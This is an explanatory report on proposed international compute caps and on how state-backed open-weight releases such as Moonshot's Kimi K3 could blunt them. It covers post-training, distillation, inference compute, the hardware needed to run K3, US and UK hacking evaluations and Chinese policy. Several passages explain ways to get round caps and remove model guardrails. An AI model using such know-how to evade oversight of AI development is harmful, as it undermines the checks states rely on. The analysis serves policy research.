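# State-backed open-weight AI releases and compute-cap agreements

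## What compute caps and open-weight models are

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing used for artificial intelligence. It can limit the amount of computation a developer may use to train one model, the size of computing clusters, or the production of AI chips. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has let anyone download its weights, the numbers the model uses to compute its output. Researchers have proposed compute caps as a way for states, above all the United States and China, to slow or halt the development of dangerous AI. Companies in both countries have published the weights of strong models with their governments' encouragement. Whether such releases would weaken a cap depends on what the cap limits and what others gain from a published model.

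### How a model comes to exist

Most current AI systems are neural networks, very large formulas whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. A developer gives the network examples, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run or alter the model without asking its developer.

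A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its yardstick, at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, sixteen H100s would need about a week to do 10²² FLOP and about two years to do 10²⁴. Ten thousand would finish 10²⁴ in a little over a day. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

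Developers usually train models in stages. Pre-training sets the weights from scratch using a large body of general data. Post-training continues from the base model, usually with far less compute. The developer may fine-tune the model on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains some of the stronger model's skill with relatively little compute. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Producing one answer takes very little compute compared with a training run.

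There is more than one way to count the compute used to train a model that builds on an earlier one. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, his 2025 essay on stopping short of superintelligence, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute counts it cumulatively. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train the original model, and a distilled model's total includes its teacher's compute. By that rule, a small model that took 10²³ FLOP to train on the outputs of a 10²⁶ FLOP model counts as slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues go by date instead. Their draft treats any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect as post-training, which has its own, lower limit.

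People often use "open-weight" and "open-source" as synonyms, but they differ. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code from which anyone can rebuild the program. The nearest equivalent in AI would include the training code and training data along with the weights. An open-weight release usually leaves out the code and data, so recipients can run the model, tune it and distil from it, but cannot rebuild it from scratch. For a compute cap, the weights matter more than the code and data, because anyone who has the weights can skip the training run that a cap could otherwise stop.

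### Three kinds of cap

The most direct compute cap is a limit on each training run. States agree on a number of FLOP and forbid any run above it, often with a lower threshold above which developers must report the run or get permission. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a "compute pause button", describes chips with tamper-proof counters that halt after a set number of operations, and chips that need a new licence after each allotment. It also describes how a developer could evade a limit applied chip by chip, by splitting a large run into many small ones that each stay under it.

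A cap on cluster size limits how many chips may work together or how fast the combined machine may run. It is meant to make a forbidden training run impossibly slow on any hardware that inspectors are not watching. Regulators could restrict the number of chips that can exchange data, or the bandwidth between them. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that limiting bandwidth will keep working, because DeepMind researchers have shown that developers can spread large-scale training over connections with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed, with comparable model performance.

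A cap on chip production applies at the earliest point in the supply chain. Governments would license the factories and give each country's manufacturers a quota of high-performance chips, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances. A quota does not affect chips already sold, so Scher and colleagues insist on finding the existing stock as well. In their view, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they become a small share of the world's total. The more complete proposals combine several of these limits, because each has a gap that another can partly cover.

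### Why proposers chose compute

Proposers of compute caps ultimately want to limit dangerous capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit on what the trained system can do, but say nobody can confidently predict that before training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the failures that nobody has thought of yet. A developer can, however, estimate the compute of a run before it begins, and the estimate gives some indication of how capable the model will be. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, attributes this to "scaling laws", the observed tendency of models to become more capable as their training compute grows. Among the alternatives the review considers, model architecture and the quality of training data are hard to measure, and the number of weights rises with training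 compute but is harder to monitor.

Compute is also easier to control than software for physical reasons. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre points out that software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, while AI chips are expensive and very hard to make. He compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, lists the bottlenecks in the supply chain. ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. An inspectorate could plausibly monitor that many companies, but not everyone who writes code.

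Compute is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes a worse one over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year as algorithms improve. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over two years, and a fixed cap will allow more capable models every year. To address this, their draft lets a technical body revise the thresholds and restricts research on better algorithms, a restriction they acknowledge is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

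Lower thresholds are also harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could usually detect a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts, if the owner doesn't try to hide it. A data centre of 1,000 has rooftop cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-metre container. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-research analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

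### The ceilings that researchers have proposed

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give specific numbers. All four come from researchers and advocacy groups, not governments. The table lists the numbers as they appear in Koopmanschap and Barten's taxonomy, including those from *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The conversions into H100s are simple division.

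| Proposal | Forbidden above (total FLOP) | Monitoring, licence or reporting above | Limits on clusters or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Forbidden above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s); licence above 10¹⁷ (about 100) |
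| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Forbidden above 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s); reporting above 10¹⁸ (about 1,000) |

The entries in the table limit different things. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows clusters of more than 16 chips, but only at declared sites that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s limits how fast an AI system may run while producing output, so it restricts inference more than the size of a data centre. His cap of 10²⁷ FLOP covers all the compute behind a model's output, including training.

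The 10²⁵ entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least certain. Their paper mentions it as an initial ceiling, often cited in regulatory proposals, that triggers closer scrutiny when a developer crosses it. That is weaker than the outright ban listed in the taxonomy's table. The paper mentions 10²⁰ FLOP/s for clusters in the same way. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the group may well have intended the stricter reading.

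Earlier proposals mostly set lower ceilings. In 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, and Scholefield and colleagues give its threshold as 10²¹ FLOP, a millionth of the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*. The highest of the current four ceilings is a thousand times the lowest, and the difference matters for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues use estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI about 5 × 10²⁴ on its open-weight gpt-oss-120B. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would have forbidden both models, while 10²⁵ would have allowed them.

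Scher and colleagues set their ceiling below the existing frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they count between 50 and 100 models already above it in mid-2025. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose tonnage limits obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. The precedent does not fit models with public weights, because nobody can delete every copy.

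No international compute cap is in force as of late 2026. The closest legal measures have been domestic or regional thresholds that trigger duties but forbid nothing. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump rescinded it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist, and they suggest building towards it in stages.

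### Where a release escapes a cap

A compute cap limits how much computation developers can use to train a model, but it doesn't stop them from publishing the weights. Suppose a state-backed company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights. The company has complied with the agreement, yet everyone who downloads the weights now has the model's capabilities, including people who could never have assembled the chips to train it. If the company had instead trained the model with 10²⁶ FLOP and published it a month before the cap took effect, the model would already be in circulation when the agreement began to prohibit training others like it. Aguirre argues for controlling hardware because software can be copied freely. For the same reason, no inspectorate could count the copies of a published model or recall them.

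Blunting a cap means reducing what it achieves once it is in force, as the company does in the first case. Pre-empting a cap means releasing models before it takes effect, so that it starts from a higher baseline or states never agree to it. Either can be unintentional, for example when a company publishes weights to win customers without considering arms control. The term "strategic release" covers only the publication of weights that a state supports or directs in order to change what other states can do or will agree to. No cap exists yet, so any claim about how states would use releases under one is an inference from what they do and say without it.

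## What a released model lets others do under a compute cap

Anyone who downloads a model can use it as it is, train it further, train another model on its outputs, use more computing power per answer, or copy any methods its developer published with it. These uses need very different amounts of hardware, so a cap based on chip counts limits some of them much more effectively than others.

### Compute already spent

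Suppose someone owns 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. At a rounded 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 40 years. If a developer published the weights of a model trained with that much compute, the owner could download them in hours or days. Post-training the model would then take about a week with 10²² FLOP, or about 10 weeks with 10²³ FLOP. Real runs would take somewhat longer.

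Estimates for real models suggest that 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a realistic size. A common rule of thumb puts pre-training at six FLOP per active parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, states that K2 has one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

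Moonshot published the weights of K2's successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the weights. If Moonshot pre-trained it on the same number of tokens as K2, the run took about 10²⁵ FLOP, though the true figure could be well above or below that. K3's training run very probably exceeded the strictest proposed ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, and stayed below the loosest, 10²⁷.

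Without further training, recipients get only the capabilities the model had on the day of its release. Improving it takes new compute, and even running it takes enough chips to hold it in memory.

### The hardware needed to run Kimi K3

Running a model at a useful speed normally requires fitting all its weights into the memory of one chip or several linked chips. K3's weights take up 2,800 GB at one byte per parameter, which requires 35 H100s of 80 GB each, or 1,400 GB at half a byte, which requires 18. The half-byte figure is closer to the actual size because Moonshot trained K3 to work with coarse four-bit numbers and publishes most of its weights in a four-bit format called MXFP4. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, measured the download at 1,561 GB, or about four and a half bits per parameter. The weights alone therefore need 20 H100s, and the text being processed needs further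 memory. A cluster of 16 H100s, with 1,280 GB, cannot hold the weights.

Newer chips reduce the number needed to run the model. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, reports that Kimi K3 can "barely fit" in one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. It needs at least 16 of the earlier B200 chips. Each B300 has 288 GB of memory (vLLM, 2026), so eight have about as much as 29 H100s. They are also much faster than eight H100s, so an agreement that converted chips into H100-equivalents would probably count the machine as more than 16 H100-equivalents.

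Serving many users takes more hardware. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* describes set-ups with 32 H200s or 16 GB200s for a single copy of the model, and Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) quotes Moonshot's recommendation of 64 or more chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set of deployment instructions, includes a configuration for eight AMD chips and links to a version of the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, so a register of only Nvidia hardware would miss some of the machines that can run K3.

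Running K3 therefore uses hardware that inspectors could see, but mainly if they already know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even a data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents is hard to recognise from outside. One eight-chip server would be far harder to recognise, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records or a chip register. An owner who accepts very slow answers can also keep most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, which no proposed cap counts.

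Many users will rent the hardware. Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour at its spare-capacity rate. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a rental company of that size would operate in a monitored facility, where monitors would check whether its chips were training new models or running existing ones. The draft is meant to preserve the use of existing AI, so serving K3 to customers would probably comply.

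Smaller releases fit under the limit more easily. Kimi K2.6, a later model in the K2 line, takes up about 620 GB at four bits per parameter, and GMI Cloud, another rental company, lists eight H100s, half of the largest unmonitored cluster, as the minimum for running it well. If K2.6 builds on K2's pre-training, its training took at least 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, three times the strictest ceiling. A cap on training does little to restrict the use of such a model after its release.

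### The US and UK tests of Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government testing bodies, jointly evaluated K3's hacking skills just before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI (2026) reports two tests. ExploitBench, built at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tests whether it can turn them into working attacks. It has 41 tasks, with credit for partial progress. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

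K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks a month earlier. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average. In the network simulation, K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven.

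CAISI calls the results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the choice of tests, so K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a planted route through it. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

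The comparison also understates what a release changes. The evaluators switched off the safeguards around the US models to measure their full capability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a user without special access, K3 may be much closer to a stronger but guarded model than the scores suggest. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* adds that recipients can remove whatever guardrails an open model has, although it says Chinese open models do not appear capable enough to do much damage yet.

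### How far post-training can raise an old model

Anyone who receives a released model can train it further to improve it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats this as a gap in rules based on training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards its reporting threshold. A developer could therefore train a model to just below the threshold, improve it through heavy fine-tuning, and never report it. Once a model is published, people who did not train it could use the same loophole.

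They estimate that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain in a language model's general performance, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. They recommend counting fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15% of that amount. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 15% is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the 16 H100s about six years. For K2 it is about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about eleven months. By this measure, the owner of a small cluster can do little to raise a large model's general ability.

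The estimate concerns general performance, though, and fine-tuning often has a much larger effect on narrow tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of fine-tuned models, including Google's mathematics model Minerva, in which fine-tuning used under 10% of the original compute but could still have a significant impact on particular skills. They acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings. The three families also predate the large-scale reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach models to reason through long tasks.

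More recent releases suggest that this kind of post-training can do more. Scher and colleagues use compute estimates of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it. Both numbers are rounded, so their difference gives only a rough idea of the extra compute, perhaps several times 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s couldn't do that much computation in any reasonable time, but a company with a thousand could do it in under two weeks.

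Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October 2026, is a more direct comparison. According to the Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company describes it as an upgraded K3 made with "significantly greater computing resources during post-training". The download is the same size as K3's. The score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Moonshot reports 65.7%, above GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

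All of these figures come from the company selling the model, which looks less competitive on a broader index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put K3.1 Pro at 47 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late November, against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The post-training clearly improved K3 on certain kinds of work but did not close the overall gap.

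K3's developers expected gains from post-training to hit a limit, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. They observed that open models had been improving mainly through better reinforcement learning while staying at around one trillion parameters, so ever more advanced methods were being applied to a foundation of the same size. This was part of their reason for building a model nearly three times as large. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a compatible view in *On Kimi K3*, judging K3 closer to the closed frontier in post-training than in pre-training and attributing many of its gains to its size.

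Both sides could be right if post-training mostly brings out and sharpens what pre-training put in. An old base model would then improve quickly at first, especially on tasks that its developer had neglected, and more slowly afterwards. It is unknown how much a model like K3 can still improve, but recipients can train it further than Moonshot did. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before release. According to Moonshot's figures in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the published model solves 81% of problems on one cyber benchmark, and the unrestricted version solves 90.5%. That reduction is modest, and because it concerns a narrow skill, it is the kind that further fine-tuning is most likely to undo.

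### Distillation and model expansion

A released model can also serve as the teacher in distillation. So can a closed one, but its developer controls access, can hide the model's reasoning, and can ban customers who appear to be collecting answers to train on. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences of this kind in October 2026 and that DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with the tighter restrictions. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over recipients, who can generate as many answers as their hardware allows and read the probability the model assigned to every possible next token. Those probabilities give a student model more information than the chosen token alone.

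Generating the teacher's answers takes little compute by the standards of a training run. Each token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so 100 billion tokens from K3 need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Training a small student with 10 billion active parameters on those tokens needs another 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Together, the two steps would occupy the 16 H100s for about three weeks, if K3 could fit in their memory.

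The answers might cost from $10,000 to $1 million. The low figure uses the $0.10 per million tokens that SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives as the cost of serving K3 efficiently on a coding workload. That rate averages cheap input tokens with more expensive output tokens, so it is too low for a job that is mostly output. The high figure uses Moonshot's retail price of $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. Neither figure includes the student's training or the researchers' time.

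Training a student model from a released teacher can save a lot of compute, but a powerful student still needs a substantial amount. Pistillo and Villalobos advise regulators to assume that model reuse can cut the necessary compute by a factor of up to about ten. Model reuse includes distillation and two related techniques from reinforcement learning, kickstarting and reincarnation, in which a new system starts from what an earlier one learned. A student that would have needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from scratch might need 2 × 10²⁴ with a good teacher. Neither the executive order nor the EU's AI Act made clear whether to count the teacher's compute when the teacher itself was below the threshold.

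They identify a similar gap for model expansion, which adds parameters to a trained model and continues training, so the larger model doesn't have to be trained from scratch. They estimate the saving at 20 to 76%. The table applies their estimates to a model in the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP class. It ignores memory, so the times for a model as large as K3 are hypothetical.

| Task | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
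|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | 2 × 10²⁵ | 40 years |
| Expand an existing model, saving 20 to 76% | 4.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 10 to 32 years |
| Fine-tune with 15% of the original compute | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 years |
| Distil or otherwise reuse a model, saving tenfold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| Post-train with a smaller budget | 10²³ | 10 weeks |
| Post-train with a very small budget | 10²² | 1 week |

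Only the last two rows are practical for someone with 16 chips. The others matter to companies and governments with thousands of chips, whose runs inspectors are more likely to find. The risk from these larger developers depends on how the cap counts compute. If a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP ignored the compute behind the starting model, a developer could use distillation or expansion to reach the 2 × 10²⁵ class without breaking the rules.

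A student's ability also depends on its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos allow that reuse can produce a model better than the original, but the improvement over the teacher has to come from the student's own further training. The White House claimed that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, though Semafor notes that some AI experts doubt it. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that distillation might explain why K3 came close to Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind in hacking and mathematics. That would mean distillation passed on only some of the teacher's skills. But the same pattern could arise if Moonshot had concentrated on coding, so K3 is weak evidence that distillation is limited in this way.

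### Heavier use of compute at inference

Models can often do better with more compute per problem, by reasoning for longer or by producing many attempts and choosing among them. Training thresholds do not cover this extra compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute usually substitutes for about 100 times as much training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute replaces 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. By the first estimate, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁵ on suitable tasks by using several hundred times as much compute per answer.

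Anyone who holds the weights can make this trade without asking the developer. At SemiAnalysis's price, a task that used 100 million tokens would cost about $10, which is little for a valuable problem but far too much for routine ones. The user pays this for every task, whereas a developer pays for training once. The number of tasks is also limited by the chips available. SemiAnalysis's highest measured throughput was 12,566 tokens per second per B300, so an eight-chip machine could process at most about 8.7 billion tokens a day, enough for 87 such tasks.

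K3's published scores already include some of the gain from extra reasoning, so a recipient can't add the full gain on top of them. Moonshot ran its benchmarks at the highest reasoning setting, and Semafor describes the model as using "crazy amounts of tokens" compared with its US counterparts.

Extra inference has not been enough for some tasks. In the US and UK network simulation, K3 failed nine times out of ten, even though each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. More attempts would have produced more successes. But on ExploitBench, K3 did not reach the highest level in any of the 41 tasks, and the results do not show whether more computing would have changed that, or how much it would have taken. Pistillo and Villalobos also say that the substitution works only within certain limits.

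A cap on the speed of AI systems, such as the one Anthony Aguirre has proposed, would directly limit how much capability developers can gain through inference. A cap on training runs would not, and it could even encourage developers who cannot gain capability through training to seek it through inference.

### Published training methods

Some releases include knowledge as well as weights. The report on K2 described a new optimizer, MuonClip, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The Decoder reported that with K3, Moonshot AI published a technical report, fast code for its attention mechanism, a library for communication between chips, and tools for running AI agents at scale. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, K3's design and training recipe gave about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2.

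If Moonshot's claim is right and the gain carries over to other developers, they would need less compute to reach a given capability. Matching K2, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ with the newer methods. That is slightly above the strictest proposed ceiling, and one more improvement of similar size would bring it well below. Moonshot's figure summarizes its own experiments, and other developers may not reproduce the full gain, particularly without the training data.

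Other people can also improve published methods quickly. According to the vLLM developers, Moonshot released its code for K3's new attention layers, an independent programmer sped it up on H100s, and the developers checked his changes and added them to vLLM within a day. These changes reduced the compute needed to run K3, and the same kind of exchange can reduce the compute needed to train the next model.

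A developer with a more efficient training method still needs chips, data and skilled staff, and a large run remains visible to inspectors. Methods also spread through papers, conferences and employees who change jobs, so a ban on publishing weights would not stop most of this. Another reason to treat weights and methods separately is that the most advanced developers have little use for a weaker model's weights but can adopt a better training method from anyone.

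### How far open models trail the frontier

Researchers usually measure the open-weight lag by taking the best score an open model has achieved and finding when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in 2026. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) found that the gap on a single index had been shrinking steadily and would reach zero on that date. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, however, the gap had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On that day, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

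Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a single set of tests cannot measure models from all periods fairly, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. An old test that every strong model passes makes the gap look smaller than it is. The Decoder reports that UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in early 2025. Barry's later analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at the upper end of that range. The strongest open model in Barry's analysis was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

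The lag could also grow to as much as nine months, according to estimates reported by Tom's Hardware, as the United States closes off Chinese access to rented chips in other Asian countries and American companies make distillation harder. Even nine months is not long for defenders. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes UK AISI's warning that they have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

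In these figures, every open model trails the best closed ones, and Moonshot itself says that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at launch. Publishing K3 gave its capabilities to many more people but did not raise the highest level of capability in the world. Such a release would undermine a cap meant to keep an existing capability in a few hands, for whatever the released model can do, but not a cap meant to stop anyone from building something more dangerous than today's best model.

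The separation becomes less clear over time because leading developers can use published methods, and a strong open model can help with research. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of its team's work optimizing low-level chip code. A released model could do the same for any laboratory, including one trying to get more capability out of a fixed amount of compute.

No one has measured how far open-weight models lag closed ones under a cap. Today's figures describe open developers who train at large scale and may learn from closed models that keep improving. If a cap stopped closed models from improving, open models might catch up within months. But the cap would also forbid the large training runs that open developers have used to follow closed ones. They would have to close the remaining gap through better methods, post-training and more compute at inference, and evidence from K3.1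 Pro suggests that this would work faster for coding than for general ability.

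## How China's government and companies support open releases

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), counts 22 models from five Chinese developers that on 4 December 2025 ranked above the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, which scores models by users' votes. China's government praises such releases and pays for part of the electricity, computing and education behind them. But the companies have their own reasons for publishing weights, and they can get much of the government support without publishing.

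### Endorsement in national policy

China's government backed open-source software long before today's language models existed. In the early 2000s it funded Red Flag Linux, an operating system meant to replace Microsoft Windows. In 2020, technology companies and state-affiliated bodies founded the OpenAtom Foundation to promote open-source work. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) explains this support as a way to encourage domestic innovation and rely less on foreign proprietary software.

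The State Council, China's cabinet, applied the same policy to AI in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). "Open-Source and Open" is one of the plan's four basic principles. Under that heading, the council promises to "advocate the concept of open-source sharing" among companies, universities and research institutes, and calls for sharing technology between military and civilian users. The plan predates large language models, so "open-source" probably referred to software and research platforms rather than model weights.

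The council was more specific in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the policy known as AI Plus. The policy is mainly meant to spread the use of AI, with adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In one article, the council promises to support open-source communities and projects with international influence. It also encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source contributions and to count such contributions when assessing staff. Chinese universities operate under state direction, so this encouragement probably has more force for them than it would for a private company. In another article, the council describes AI as "an international public good" and calls for open-source technology that poorer countries can use.

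Luong reports that the draft 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) kept the emphasis on an open ecosystem. The draft also called for exploring routes to "general artificial intelligence", which in Chinese policy documents means AI with broad abilities, not necessarily AI that matches humans.

The passages on open source in the 2017 plan and in AI Plus use verbs such as "support", "encourage" and "promote". They set a direction that officials and companies can benefit from following, but they do not require any developer to publish its weights.

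### Xi's speech and the World AI Cooperation Organization

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, attending in person for the first time. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, probably referring to US export controls on chips.

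Xi pledged that over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars, build AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and enable 30 countries to use its weather-warning system. He announced no money for open models and did not commit China to keep publishing them. The closest statement to such a commitment came from an official quoted in the Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026), who said that China would provide "open-source, high-performance large models to the world".

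The day before the speech, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The other founders include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Laos. Premier Li Qiang had announced the plan at the previous year's conference, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. The agreement's stated aim is for AI to be beneficial, safe and fair, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

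Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees the organisation as a rival to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. She thinks the offer appeals to countries that cannot afford the leading US models, but notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance bodies have not been very successful. She wants to see a broader range of members before she believes this one is gaining ground.

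Moonshot announced Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference, and DigiChina's introduction calls the timing "seemingly coordinated". The timing is only weak evidence of official direction, because a company could choose that week for the publicity without instruction from the state.

### Money and computing

AI Plus calls for more public funding, long-term investment and government purchasing for AI as a whole, without making this support conditional on publishing models. Much of the local support is also not tied to publication. Luong reports that the provinces of Gansu and Guizhou and the region of Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to 50%. Provincial governments also offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a study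 from the Takshashila Institution in India. Developers can use the vouchers for open or closed models.

The governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI, according to Luong. *On China's open source AI trajectory*, an essay in Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, quotes Beijing's city plan, which encouraged companies to build large open-source base models and backed platforms to host them. The city wanted three to five advanced base models, 100 industry models and 1,000 success stories by the end of 2025, but its targets did not specify how many of the models should be open.

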